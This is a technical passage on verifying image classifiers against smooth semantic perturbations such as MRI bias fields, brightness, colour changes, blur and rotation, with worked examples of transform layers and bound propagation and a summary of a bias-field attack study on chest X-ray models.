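$$B_{ij}(a) = \sum_{t=0}^{k}\sum_{g=0}^{k} a_{t,g} \left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^t \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^g.$$

Each power runs from 0 to $k$ separately, so there are $(k+1)^2$ coefficients: 4 at order one, 9 at order two and 16 at order three. The additive field doubles the 16 to the 32 counted earlier. "Third-order" is slightly misleading, because the last term contains both positions cubed and has a total degree of six. Under the other common convention, which limits the sum of the two powers to three, there are 10 coefficients.

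The new pixel values depend linearly on the coefficients, so a single linear layer in front of the classifier can produce them.

### The ranges in the published experiments

Henriksen and Lomuscio's experiments use third-order multiplicative fields without the additive part. A single number $\epsilon$ sets the range of every coefficient. The constant coefficient $a_{0,0}$ lies between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$, and each of the other fifteen lies between $-\epsilon/15$ and $\epsilon/15$. Setting those fifteen to zero leaves a uniform contrast change, so the allowed fields include every such change of up to $\epsilon$. They aren't designed to cover uniform brightness shifts, because they have no additive part.

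How far can one pixel change? Write its position as $(u, v)$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. None of the terms is ever negative, so the gain is greatest when every coefficient is at its upper limit and smallest when every coefficient is at its lower limit. Let $p(u) = 1 + u + u^2 + u^3$. Multiplying out $p(u)\,p(v)$ gives all sixteen terms, and subtracting 1 removes the constant one, so

$$|B(u,v) - 1| \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{15}\big(p(u)\,p(v) - 1\big).$$

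Near the origin, where $u$ and $v$ are close to 0, $p(u)\,p(v)$ is close to 1 and the limit is about $\epsilon$. In the opposite corner, where $u$ and $v$ are both 1, the product is 16 and the limit is $2\epsilon$. Pixels are usually numbered from the top left, so the bottom-right corner can change by twice as much as the top-left one. The limit in the other two corners is only $1.2\epsilon$.

The difference between this corner and the others comes entirely from where the formula places its origin, not from any scanner or lens. A certificate for a scan therefore may not hold for the same scan and field turned upside down.

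The fifteen varying coefficients also limit how uneven a field can be. The gain can differ by at most $\epsilon$ between any two points of the same image, and only the gains at the top-left and bottom-right corners can differ by that much. If the shading varies only from left to right, just three of the fifteen coefficients can contribute, and the gain can differ by at most $\epsilon/5$.

A benchmark in the 2022 verification competition used $\epsilon = 0.06$. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) attributes this value to the original work. At this value, the gain lies between 0.94 and 1.06 near the origin and between 0.88 and 1.12 in the far corner. A white pixel in the far corner can therefore darken by 0.12, or about 31 steps out of 255, compared with the 2 steps allowed in the competition results above.

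However, 0.06 allows only modest shading. The gain can differ by at most 6 percentage points from corner to corner and 1.2 from left to right, whereas non-uniformity in MRI is commonly 10–20%. Much of the permitted change is a uniform brightening or darkening of the whole scan.

Henriksen and Lomuscio's later results are harder to compare with a real scanner because their tables list $\epsilon$ as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and the paper doesn't give a unit. Taken literally, 40 would allow a constant coefficient from −39 to 41, which would turn an image black or white, so the intended values must be smaller. At the largest setting, the gain in the far corner ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 if the numbers are percentages, or from about 0.69 to 1.31 if they are steps out of 255.

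### Other ways to write a smooth field

Legendre polynomials, which some MRI correction methods use, would remove the preference for one corner. They measure position from −1 to 1, with 0 at the centre of the image, and the first four are

$$1, \qquad s, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(3s^2 - 1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(5s^3 - 3s).$$

Products of Legendre polynomials can describe exactly the same third-order fields as products of plain powers, but a box of coefficient ranges allows a different set of fields. Every Legendre polynomial has absolute value 1 at both ends of the interval, so with the same ranges as before, the field has the same limit at all four corners.

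| Place in the image | Largest change, plain powers | Largest change, Legendre | Plain powers at ε = 0.06 | Legendre at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | ε | 2ε | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Centre | 1.17ε | 1.08ε | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Top-right and bottom-left corners | 1.2ε | 2ε | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Bottom-right corner | 2ε | 2ε | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The basis matters even more for a field that is brightest in the middle, which is the shape of ordinary vignetting. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, simulate a field of this kind in three dimensions. On a flat slice through the centre of the scan it is

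$$B(u,v) = 1 - \lambda\left[(u - 0.5)^2 + (v - 0.5)^2\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is its strength. Expanding the squares gives coefficients of $\lambda$ on $u$ and $v$ and $-\lambda$ on $u^2$ and $v^2$. These pull in opposite directions and largely cancel, so even faint shading needs large coefficients. With $\epsilon = 0.06$, each can be at most 0.004, and so $\lambda$ can be at most 0.004. The weakest field that Mielcarz and colleagues tested has $\lambda = 0.6$, which is 150 times stronger. The Legendre version of the box would allow a $\lambda$ of 0.024, six times more than plain powers but still only a twenty-fifth of 0.6. Changing the basis would help, then, but most of the shortfall comes from dividing $\epsilon$ by 15.

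Simulators generally use much larger fields. The *RandomBiasField* function in TorchIO, a software library for medical images, also combines polynomials, by default of order three with coefficients of up to 0.5. The limit of 0.004 above is 125 times smaller, although the two programs may not scale position in the same way. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a robustness study of brain tumour segmentation, applies fields with peak swings of 30%, 50% and 80%. Simulators like these draw random fields to train or test a network. A wide range adds little work because they don't need to search all of it, whereas a verifier has to prove its claim for every field in the range.

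The field can also be defined as the exponential of a smooth function, which keeps the gain positive. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) does this with a grid of control points joined by B-splines, much as N4 does, and caps the corruption with one number. The exponential would make verification harder, because the pixel values would no longer depend linearly on the parameters.

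One could also cap the gain itself under the polynomial definition by requiring $1 - \epsilon \le B_{ij}(a) \le 1 + \epsilon$ at every pixel, which is a set of linear conditions on the coefficients. This cap would treat all the corners alike and allow stronger shading without allowing a larger change at any single pixel. However, the permitted coefficients would no longer form the box that most verification tools expect.

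### An attack on chest X-ray classifiers

Tian and colleagues showed in 2020 that smooth bias fields can change a classifier's diagnosis. They first used an ordinary adversarial attack to adjust the field pixel by pixel, which is possible because taking logarithms makes the field additive. This fooled the classifier, but the resulting field looked like noise, and nothing in an X-ray machine would produce it.

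They then restricted the logarithm of the field to a polynomial of degree up to ten. (Their formula for the number of coefficients gives 55, although the sum as printed has only 45 terms.) They also let the attack warp the coordinates smoothly, using a 16 by 16 grid of control points, so that it could adjust the field locally. The attack takes ten steps. Each step moves every coefficient and control point by 0.06 in the direction that increases the classifier's error, while penalties discourage large coefficients and strong warping.

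The data were 5,863 chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia, and the targets were three standard networks with accuracies of 88% to 89%. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The diagonal entries are for attacks where the attacker had access to the target network, and the other entries are for attacks where the attacker designed the field on one network and used it against another.

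| Field designed on | Attack on ResNet50 | Attack on DenseNet121 | Attack on MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 38.69 | 14.05 | 7.57 |
| DenseNet121 | 7.78 | 34.49 | 5.95 |
| MobileNet | 20.07 | 18.98 | 33.51 |

The errors went both ways, including pneumonia cases that the network then classified as normal. Ordinary noise attacks did better on the network they were designed for, and most of them succeeded every time. But they almost never worked on a second network, where the best success rate was 2.53%. Tian and colleagues think smooth fields transfer better because they are more realistic and expose weaknesses that the networks share. Size may also matter, since they capped the noise at 0.1 per pixel and put no such cap on the field.

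In a further experiment, removing the lowest powers of position from the polynomial reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet50 from 38.34% with all powers to 36.89% without power 0, 29.48% without powers 0 and 1, and 18.81% without powers 0 to 2. Making the grid of control points coarser, from 16 by 16 to 4 by 4, barely changed the result. The lowest-order terms therefore seem to account for much of the attack's success, which gives some support to modelling the threat with a low-order field, though removing powers also leaves the attacker with fewer coefficients to adjust.

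We can infer little from these rates about fields as weak as $\epsilon = 0.06$, because penalties and step sizes, rather than a fixed range, limited the attack. A scan may still be unsafe even if the attack failed, because the search followed a single path of ten steps.

### Later tests

*AVA* (Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to photographs with an attack that tunes the parameters of a physical model of vignetting, including the focal length of the lens. A second version drops the circular symmetry of real vignetting so that the attack transfers better between networks.

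The brightness tests by DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam are an additive order-zero case on chest X-rays, if the encoding was right. The convolutional network was rarely robust to the largest shift tested, even though the X-ray networks were trained with random brightness and contrast changes of about that size (magnitude 0.04). This adds to the doubt about the encoding.

Mielcarz and colleagues tested much stronger fields in August 2026. They applied seven kinds of artefact to brain tumour scans from 95 patients, each scanned with four MRI sequences, and measured how far each artefact disturbed the internal features of five large pretrained networks. Their bias field leaves the centre of the scan unchanged and reduces the gain in the corners to 0.55 at the weakest setting and −0.05 at the strongest. Clipping turns the negative values black, but the corners of a head scan are mostly air, which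 is already dark.

Of the four artefacts that act directly on the image (noise, blur, contrast changes and the bias field), the bias field caused the most consistent decline across the five networks as its strength increased. A separate program that outlines tumours and brain tissue was less affected, and its outlines on scans with the bias field stayed fairly close to those on clean scans. The two results don't conflict, because that program doesn't use the five networks' features. Neither experiment tested whether a diagnosis changed.

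## Writing the perturbation as a layer in front of the classifier

A verifier takes a box of inputs. The permitted parameters of a lighting change form such a box, but the pictures it can produce don't. If a few extra layers can compute the altered picture from the parameters, one can attach those layers to the front of the classifier and run the verifier on the combined network, whose inputs are the parameters.

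### The reduction and its proof

For a fixed image $x_0$, the altered version is a function of the parameters alone, $T(\theta) = g(x_0, \theta)$, with the pixel values of $x_0$ as constants. If linear maps and ReLUs can compute $T$ exactly, then $T$ is itself a small neural network, called the transform layer. Feeding its output to the classifier $N$ gives the transform network.

The classifier keeps its answer over the whole perturbation set $S(x_0)$ exactly when the transform network keeps its answer over the whole box of parameters. The proof takes two lines. For every $\theta$ in the box,

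$$N(T(\theta)) = N(g(x_0, \theta)),$$

and as $\theta$ runs through the box, $g(x_0, \theta)$ runs through $S(x_0)$ and no other pictures. The two networks therefore produce the same set of outputs, and their smallest margins are equal. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove the bias-field case in the same way.

The earlier brightness example set both pixels of the two-pixel network to $\beta$, which made it a transform network with one input. When a verifier finds a counterexample on such a network, it returns a value of $\beta$, and $T$ converts that value into an image.

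The argument holds only if $T$ is exact. If the layer can also produce pictures that the real operation can't, its counterexamples may be unrealistic, as with a ball. If it misses some real pictures, a certificate doesn't cover them. The equality also applies only to the true smallest margin, so a verifier can compute quite different bounds for two layers that compute the same function.

### From one solver to any verifier

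Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, introduced the idea of putting image transformations in front of a convolutional network as additional layers. They translated the added layers and the network together into constraints for a mixed-integer solver. They expressed contrast and brightness changes as $\mu x + \nu$, with a permitted range for each factor. They proved that the classifier is robust if and only if the constraints have no solution. Any solution contains the parameters of a counterexample.

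Their test network was tiny, with 1,481 nodes and an accuracy of 93% on handwritten digits. The solver settled 97 to 100 of 100 images for contrast and brightness, depending on the ranges, with a limit of 200 seconds per image. The encoding worked, but the robustness figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear which range applies to which factor. At most 2 of the 100 images were robust, even with the narrowest ranges, 0.01 to 0.03 for one factor and 0.99 to 1.01 for the other. If the first range is for brightness, the network failed on changes of a few per cent, which is surprising for such an accurate classifier. If it is for contrast, which comes first in the paper's definition, every permitted picture is almost uniformly white (assuming pixel values from 0 to 1), and the failures are expected.

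Mohapatra and colleagues made the method work with any verifier built for pixel-norm balls. Their framework, Semantify-NN (released in 2019, published in 2020), does this by writing the perturbation as ordinary network layers. They also showed that ReLUs can express colour changes that aren't linear in their parameter.

In 2021, *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* extended the encoding to shading that varies across the image, using a verifier called VeriNet. The VeriNet team then proposed the task as a competition benchmark. According to Müller and colleagues, the other entrants received a standard maximum-norm problem with 16 inputs and had five minutes to solve it. They needed no code for bias fields because the shading was already part of the network file.

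### The bias-field matrix

A bias field has the simplest transform layer, a single matrix without ReLUs. Each column corresponds to one coefficient and is the layer's output when that coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. For the multiplicative part, each column is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by one power of position.

Take the four-pixel row from the previous section, with values $(0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8)$ at positions $(0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1)$. The column for $a_0$ is the image itself. The column for $a_1$ is the image times position, $(0.05, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8)$. The layer is therefore

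$$T(a_0, a_1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.05 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.45 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a_0 \\ a_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Coefficients $(1, 0)$ return the original image. Coefficients $(1.05, -0.05)$ give $(0.2075, 0.41, 0.6075, 0.8)$, the same shaded row as before. An additive field would contribute two more columns, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1)$. These contain only powers of position because the additive part of the field doesn't depend on the image.

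A third-order multiplicative field in two dimensions needs 16 columns, so the matrix for a 32 by 32 colour image has $3{,}072 \times 16 = 49{,}152$ weights. That is roughly a seventh of the 363,000 parameters that Müller and colleagues report for each transform network in the benchmark. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the matrix has about 2.4 million weights. The weights store the image, so every test image needs its own matrix, but the classifier behind it stays the same.

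Some verifiers require the same radius for every input, but in the published experiments the constant coefficient has a wider range than the other fifteen. Substituting $a_0 = 1 + \epsilon\,\tilde a_0$ and $a_i = (\epsilon/15)\,\tilde a_i$ moves this difference into the columns of the layer's weight matrix, so every new input $\tilde a_i$ lies between −1 and 1.

Because no ReLU follows the matrix, it can also merge with a linear layer behind it. If $M$ is the bias-field matrix and the classifier starts with $Wx + b$, then

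$$W(Ma) + b = (WM)\,a + b,$$

and the verifier can go straight from the 16 coefficients to the first hidden sums. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* merges layers in a similar way to simplify its problems before giving them to a verifier.

### Brightness, contrast and clipping

A change of contrast $c$ combined with a brightness shift $\beta$ turns the image into $(1 + c)\,x_0 + \beta\mathbf{1}$. The layer has a constant part, $x_0$, and two columns. The column for $c$ is the image, and the column for $\beta$ is all ones:

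$$T(c, \beta) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.4 \\ 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1 \\ 0.4 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} c \\ \beta \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the order-zero bias field again, except that setting $c$ and $\beta$ to zero now leaves the image unchanged. Raising the contrast by half ($c = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$) turns the brightest pixel into 1.2, which is brighter than white. Also lowering the brightness by 0.4 turns the darkest pixel into −0.1 and the third one into 0.5. An ordinary image file can't store 1.2 or −0.1, so a realistic operation has to clip them.

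Mohapatra and colleagues clip with two ReLUs per value:

$$\mathrm{clip}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - 1).$$

For $v = -0.1$ both terms are 0, so the result is 0. For 0.5 the result is $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, and for 1.2 it is $1.2 - 0.2 = 1$.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, the usual size for classifiers trained on ImageNet, clipping adds 301,056 ReLUs. For a 32 by 32 image it adds 6,144, compared with the 45,000 nodes in each of the benchmark's transform networks. Many of these ReLUs cause no relaxation error, because if a value stays between 0 and 1 for all permitted parameters, its first ReLU is always active and its second always inactive. A multiplicative field with positive gain can't make a value negative, so only the upper limit matters. With the benchmark's $\epsilon = 0.06$, the gain is at most 1.12, so only values above about 0.89 can exceed 1.

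The form of the clipping layer affects the bounds. Suppose $v$ can lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so that the clipped value lies between 0.9 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 1)$ between 0 and 0.1, so their difference comes out between 0.8 and 1.1, which is wider than if nothing had been clipped. The nested form

$$\mathrm{clip}(v) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(v)\big)$$

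computes the same function with the same number of ReLUs, and interval arithmetic gives exactly 0.9 to 1.

Henriksen and Lomuscio's definitions don't include clipping, so a certificate covers the unclipped arrays, which may have values below 0 or above 1. These match the real pictures only for parameters that cause no clipping. For other parameters, a counterexample may be an array that no image file could hold, and the classifier may fail on a real picture despite the certificate. For example, a classifier might rely on the difference between two neighbouring pixels with values 0.8 and 0.9. A brightness shift of 0.3 gives 1.1 and 1.2 without clipping, which preserves the difference, but a camera would record both pixels as 1.

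Clipping isn't always the right description. MRI shading arises before software scales the scan to the range 0 to 1. If the software divides by the brightest value, a stronger gain at one bright spot darkens the rest of the scan instead of saturating that spot. This rescaling isn't linear in the coefficients.

### Hue, saturation and lightness

Semantify-NN can also change every pixel's hue, saturation or lightness while keeping the other two fixed. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, which Mohapatra and colleagues measure from 0 to 6 instead of 0° to 360°. Saturation is how vivid the colour is. Lightness, $l$, is the midpoint between the largest and smallest of the red, green and blue values.

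To change the hue, let $m$ be the smallest of a pixel's three values and $d$ the difference between the largest and the smallest. Both are constants for a given pixel. With $h'$ as the new hue, the new values are

$$R' = m + d\,\phi_R(h'), \qquad G' = m + d\,\phi_G(h'), \qquad B' = m + d\,\phi_B(h').$$

As the hue goes round the wheel, each $\phi$ rises from 0 to 1, stays there, falls back and stays at 0. These are straight segments, so ReLUs can reproduce them exactly. Writing $\sigma_i(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t - i)$, which bends at $i$,

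$$\begin{aligned} \phi_R &= 1 - \sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_4 - \sigma_5, \\ \phi_G &= \sigma_0 - \sigma_1 - \sigma_3 + \sigma_4, \\ \phi_B &= \sigma_2 - \sigma_3 - \sigma_5 + \sigma_6, \end{aligned}$$

where every $\sigma_i$ is applied to $h'$. For example, an orange pixel with red, green and blue values $(0.8, 0.4, 0.2)$ has $m = 0.2$, $d = 0.6$ and hue $1/3$. Moving the hue by 1, a sixth of the wheel, gives $h' = 4/3$. Then $\phi_R = 2/3$, $\phi_G = 1$ and $\phi_B = 0$, and the pixel becomes the yellowish green $(0.6, 0.8, 0.2)$.

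The formulas are exact for hues between 0 and 6. Just beyond 6, green should start rising again, but $\phi_G$ stays at 0, so a reddish pixel whose hue shifts past 6 needs an extra term, $\sigma_6$.

Changing the saturation moves the three values towards $l$ or away from it. If the old saturation is $s$ and the new one is $s'$, the new red value is

$$R' = l + \frac{R - l}{s}\,\big(\sigma_0(s') - \sigma_1(s')\big),$$

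and green and blue follow the same rule. The last bracket is the clipping formula, which keeps the saturation between 0 and 1. A grey pixel has $s = 0$, and the layer can simply leave it alone, because its three values all equal $l$ already.

For lightness, Mohapatra and colleagues use two functions of the new value $l'$:

$$R' = \frac{R - l}{1 - |2l - 1|}\,\phi_1(l') + \phi_2(l').$$

Here $\phi_2$ is $l'$ clipped to the range 0 to 1, and $\phi_1 = 1 - |2\phi_2 - 1|$. The function $\phi_1$ controls how far apart the three colours can be. It has to be 0 for black and white, which have no colour, and it peaks at 1 halfway between them.

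The paper defines $\phi_1$ correctly, but its ReLU version on the next line is wrong. The printed formula is $1 - \sigma_0(2l') + 2\sigma_1(2l') - \sigma_2(2l')$, which equals $|2l' - 1|$ on the range 0 to 1. The correct form is

$$\phi_1(l') = \sigma_0(2l') - 2\sigma_1(2l') + \sigma_2(2l').$$

| New lightness | Intended value | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
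| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The orange pixel above has a lightness of 0.5. With the printed formula, $\phi_1$ would be 0, so the layer would turn the pixel grey even when the lightness doesn't change. The formula is probably a misprint, since the definition just above it is right, and the code behind the paper's results may not have the same error. Anyone who builds the layer from the paper should use the corrected form. Running the layer with a change of zero and comparing its output with the original image would catch this kind of mistake.

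### Blur as a linear layer

Blur makes each new pixel depend on its neighbours, but this doesn't complicate the layer, because the neighbours are constants too. Brückner and Lomuscio use kernels whose entries are linear in a strength $t$, so that $K(t) = B + tA$ for two fixed tables $A$ and $B$. Applying a kernel to an image, written $*$, is a linear operation, and so

$$x_0 * K(t) = x_0 * B + t\,(x_0 * A).$$

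Their example is a diagonal camera shake across 3 by 3 pixels. At strength 0 the kernel has to leave the image unchanged, so it has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. At strength 1 it has to average three pixels along the diagonal, each with weight $1/3$. A straight line between these two requirements takes the centre entry from 1 to $1/3$ and the two diagonal neighbours from 0 to $1/3$:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

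For a pixel of value 0.3 whose upper-right neighbour is 0.9 and whose lower-left neighbour is 0.6, table $B$ gives 0.3 and table $A$ gives $0.3 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3$. The new value is therefore $0.3 + 0.3t$. At full strength ($t = 1$) that is 0.6, the average of the three pixels.

Ordinary machine-learning software can apply the two tables to the whole image, one colour channel at a time. The transform layer then has $x_0 * A$ as its only column and $x_0 * B$ as its constant part. Each additional strength parameter in the kernel adds one table and one column. Haze fits the same pattern, with the fog colour minus the image, $C - x_0$, as the column.

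The certificate covers the pictures produced by kernels on the straight line between the two. At strength $t$ the picture is $(1 - t)$ times the sharp image plus $t$ times the fully blurred one. A shorter shake would instead average fewer pixels with equal weights. With a kernel nine pixels long, for example, half strength gives the centre a weight of $5/9$ and each of the other eight pixels $1/18$, whereas a shake five pixels long gives each of its five pixels a weight of $1/5$. A certificate for the long kernel at all strengths therefore doesn't cover the shorter shake.

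Sharpening can require clipping, but blurring never does, because an average of values between 0 and 1 stays in that range. Brückner and Lomuscio's sharpening kernel has 2 in the centre and $-1/4$ for each of the four nearest neighbours, so at full strength a pixel of 0.9 surrounded by pixels of 0.1 becomes 1.7. The layer they describe is linear, so it passes such values to the classifier unclipped.

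### Products of parameters and rotation

All the linear layers above multiply a parameter by a constant taken from the image. If a contrast change follows a blur of unknown strength, the new image is

$$(1 + c)\,\big(x_0 * B + t\,(x_0 * A)\big),$$

which contains the product $c\,t$. A network of linear maps and ReLUs is made of flat pieces and can't reproduce a product of two inputs exactly. Adding a brightness shift to a blur causes no such problem, because the two parameters never multiply each other.

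Movement is harder still to write as a layer, though some movements have an exact one. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives such a layer for recordings that play slightly faster or slower. Each new sample falls between two old ones and is their weighted average, where an old sample at distance $k$ has weight $\max(0, 1 - |k|)$. The distance changes in proportion to the strength of the distortion, and $|k| = \mathrm{ReLU}(k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-k)$, so linear maps and ReLUs suffice. Replacing the absolute value with ReLUs is useful because, according to the paper, existing verifiers have no specialised bounds for absolute values and lose precision on them.

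Rotation by an angle $\theta$ has no such exact form. The new pixel at position $(i, j)$, measured from the centre of the image, takes its value from the point

$$i' = i\cos\theta - j\sin\theta, \qquad j' = j\cos\theta + i\sin\theta.$$

Mohapatra and colleagues give each old pixel at distance $r$ from that point the weight $\max(0, 1 - r)$, divided by the sum of all such weights. The sines and cosines, the square root in the distance and the division are all non-linear in $\theta$.

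The weights also change abruptly with the angle. In a corner of a 224 by 224 image, about 158 pixels from the centre, the point moves 2.8 pixels for every degree of rotation, so the weight of any one old pixel is zero at most angles and briefly rises to as much as 1. A straight line that stays above this narrow peak has to be far too high at most other angles.

A verifier can still use the layer, because it needs only a straight line below and another above each function in it. The certificates remain valid, but they are much harder to obtain. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when such a verifier certifies a set of pictures in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those pictures. This does no harm with a bias field or a blur, since an average of two permitted pictures is also permitted. With rotation, however, an average shows the rotated pictures on top of each other.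 Averaging an upright stroke with the same stroke turned by 90° gives a faint cross, which a classifier should not read as the digit one. No verifier of this type can therefore certify a wide range of angles in one pass, however good its lines are. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that simply splitting the range would take about 40,000 pieces.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio avoided interpolation by moving or resizing an image only in whole-number steps. They gave each possible step a binary variable and required exactly one of these variables to be 1. To account for positions between pixels, they added a layer that lets every pixel vary independently within a small radius. They had also tried to encode the interpolation itself, but this needed too many binary variables for the solver to handle.

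## Bounding the classifier over a few parameters

The transform layer replaces thousands of pixel inputs with one brightness shift or sixteen bias-field coefficients. Whether this smaller input makes verification easier depends on how the verifier computes its bounds. With interval bound propagation, the reduction may make no difference.

### Intervals lose the link between pixels

Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that a verifier using interval bounds computes exactly the same bounds on the class scores whether it is given the classifier with a pixel-norm ball of radius $\lambda$ or the transform network with a brightness shift between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

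The transform layer computes $x_0 + \beta\mathbf{1}$. Interval arithmetic gives each pixel its own range, from $x_i - \lambda$ to $x_i + \lambda$, and loses the constraint that the same $\beta$ shifts every pixel. Together, these ranges form the pixel-norm ball. Both runs therefore pass the same box to the classifier's first layer, and every later step is identical.

Take two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.5, a shared shift of up to 0.1 either way, and a neuron that subtracts the second pixel from the first. Interval arithmetic puts the pixels between 0.5 and 0.7 and between 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference comes out between −0.1 and 0.3. In reality it never changes. Symbolic bounds store the pixels as $0.6 + \beta$ and $0.5 + \beta$, and the shift cancels:

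$$(0.6 + \beta) - (0.5 + \beta) = 0.1.$$

Image classifiers do a lot of subtraction of this kind, because a neuron that detects an edge compares the pixels on its two sides.

A bias field causes the same problem, except that the width of each pixel's range depends on the pixel's value and position. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute the problem to node dependency, the degree to which knowing some neurons' values narrows the possible values of the others. They expect this dependency to be strong when a network has few inputs, and intervals don't capture it.

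The theorem assumes that the transform layer stays separate. If the verifier first merges it with the classifier's first linear layer, the neuron above has a weight of $1 - 1 = 0$ on $\beta$, and even intervals give exactly 0.1. For the two-pixel network from the first section, with shifts of up to 1, separate layers give a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, the same as for the box. After merging, $z_1$ lies between −1 and 2 and $z_2$ between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least $1.5 + 0 - 1 = 0.5$, which certifies the classification for these shifts.

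Merging only helps with the first layer, though, and a clipping layer in between prevents it. Henriksen and Lomuscio's definition of a bias field doesn't include clipping, but their software has a clipping layer, so its certificates cover the clipped pictures.

### Symbolic bounds over one parameter

On the same two-pixel network, symbolic bounds do better still. With shifts of up to 1, $z_2$ is never negative, so $h_2 = z_2$ exactly and only $h_1$ needs a relaxation. Using the lower line $\alpha z_1$, the verifier gets

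$$1.5 + h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 1.5 + \alpha(1.5\beta + 0.5) - (0.5\beta + 0.5).$$

At $\alpha = 1/3$ the terms in $\beta$ cancel, leaving a lower bound of $7/6$, which is the true minimum. When the two pixels moved independently, the best slope gave a lower bound of $1/6$, while the true minimum was $1/2$.

Some symbolic bounds also take less computation when there are few inputs. The forward version starts at the input and carries two linear expressions for each neuron, each with one coefficient per input and a constant. According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, this takes as much computation as $2(n+1)$ ordinary passes through the network for $n$ inputs. That is 34 passes for sixteen bias-field coefficients and 6,146 for a 32 by 32 colour picture with independent pixels. CROWN and DeepPoly work backwards from the neuron they are bounding, so the number of inputs affects them less, but they have to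 repeat the calculation for each layer of ReLUs.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares the two approaches on a driving controller under brightness changes. It finds the combined network easier to verify than the controller alone, even though the combined network has many more layers, because its input is about 600 times smaller.

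### What a single pass cannot certify

Even with one parameter, a single symbolic pass that certifies a set of pictures must also certify their weighted averages. This requirement ruled out wide ranges of rotation in the previous section.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove this theorem by following two pictures and their average through the network. After a linear layer, each neuron's value for the average lies between its values for the two pictures, and so within the range the verifier computed. The linear bounds on a ReLU hold throughout that range, so they hold for the average too. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. At the end, the verifier compares class scores using linear expressions, and a linear inequality that holds for both pictures also holds for their average.

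This adds no new pictures for an unclipped bias field, but it adds a few when pixel values are clipped. For example, a brightness shift of 0.3 turns pixels of 0.8 and 0.9 into 1 and 1. Averaging the result with the original gives 0.9 and 0.95, a fairly harmless picture that no brightness shift produces.

Hue is more of a problem. Turning every colour halfway round the colour wheel gives its complement, and averaging the two gives a grey of the same lightness. A single pass that certifies hue changes over half the wheel also covers these averages, so it must certify the picture in black and white. If a classifier needs colour to tell two road signs apart, no such certificate can exist, even if the classifier labels every recoloured picture correctly.

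For wide ranges of hue or rotation, the verifier therefore has to use input splitting, which Mohapatra and colleagues call explicit splitting. The running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

Their alternative, implicit splitting, requires less computation. The verifier cuts a piece into smaller parts and works out each neuron's range on every part. It then merges each neuron's ranges by taking the lowest and highest values, and builds one set of straight lines for all the parts. This avoids repeating the most computationally intensive step and gives tighter lines for a rotation's interpolation weights, which change abruptly.

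But all the parts share the same lines, so this still counts as one pass and the theorem still applies. In a test on ten handwritten digits, with pieces of 0.5°, the verifier certified no rotation without implicit splitting. Using five parts per piece raised the average certified angle to 40°, and using twenty raised it to 50.2°. With pieces of 3°, using fifteen parts certified only 0.9°.

### How far Semantify-NN's certificates reach

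Mohapatra and colleagues tested Semantify-NN on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German road signs, using 200 random test images. The CIFAR-10 networks were only 60–70% accurate, while the others reached at least 94%. For each image, the researchers looked for the largest change they could certify and searched a grid of parameter values for the smallest change that fooled the network. That smallest change is an upper limit on any certificate.

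The table shows the averages for two CIFAR-10 networks, a fully connected one with six layers of 2,048 neurons and a small convolutional one. In the first column of results, every pixel has a range of the same width, while in the second, each pixel has its own range.

| Change | Network | Same pixel range | Own pixel range | Transform layer | Layer and splitting | Smallest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
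| Hue | Fully connected | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue | Convolutional | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Saturation | Fully connected | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Saturation | Convolutional | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
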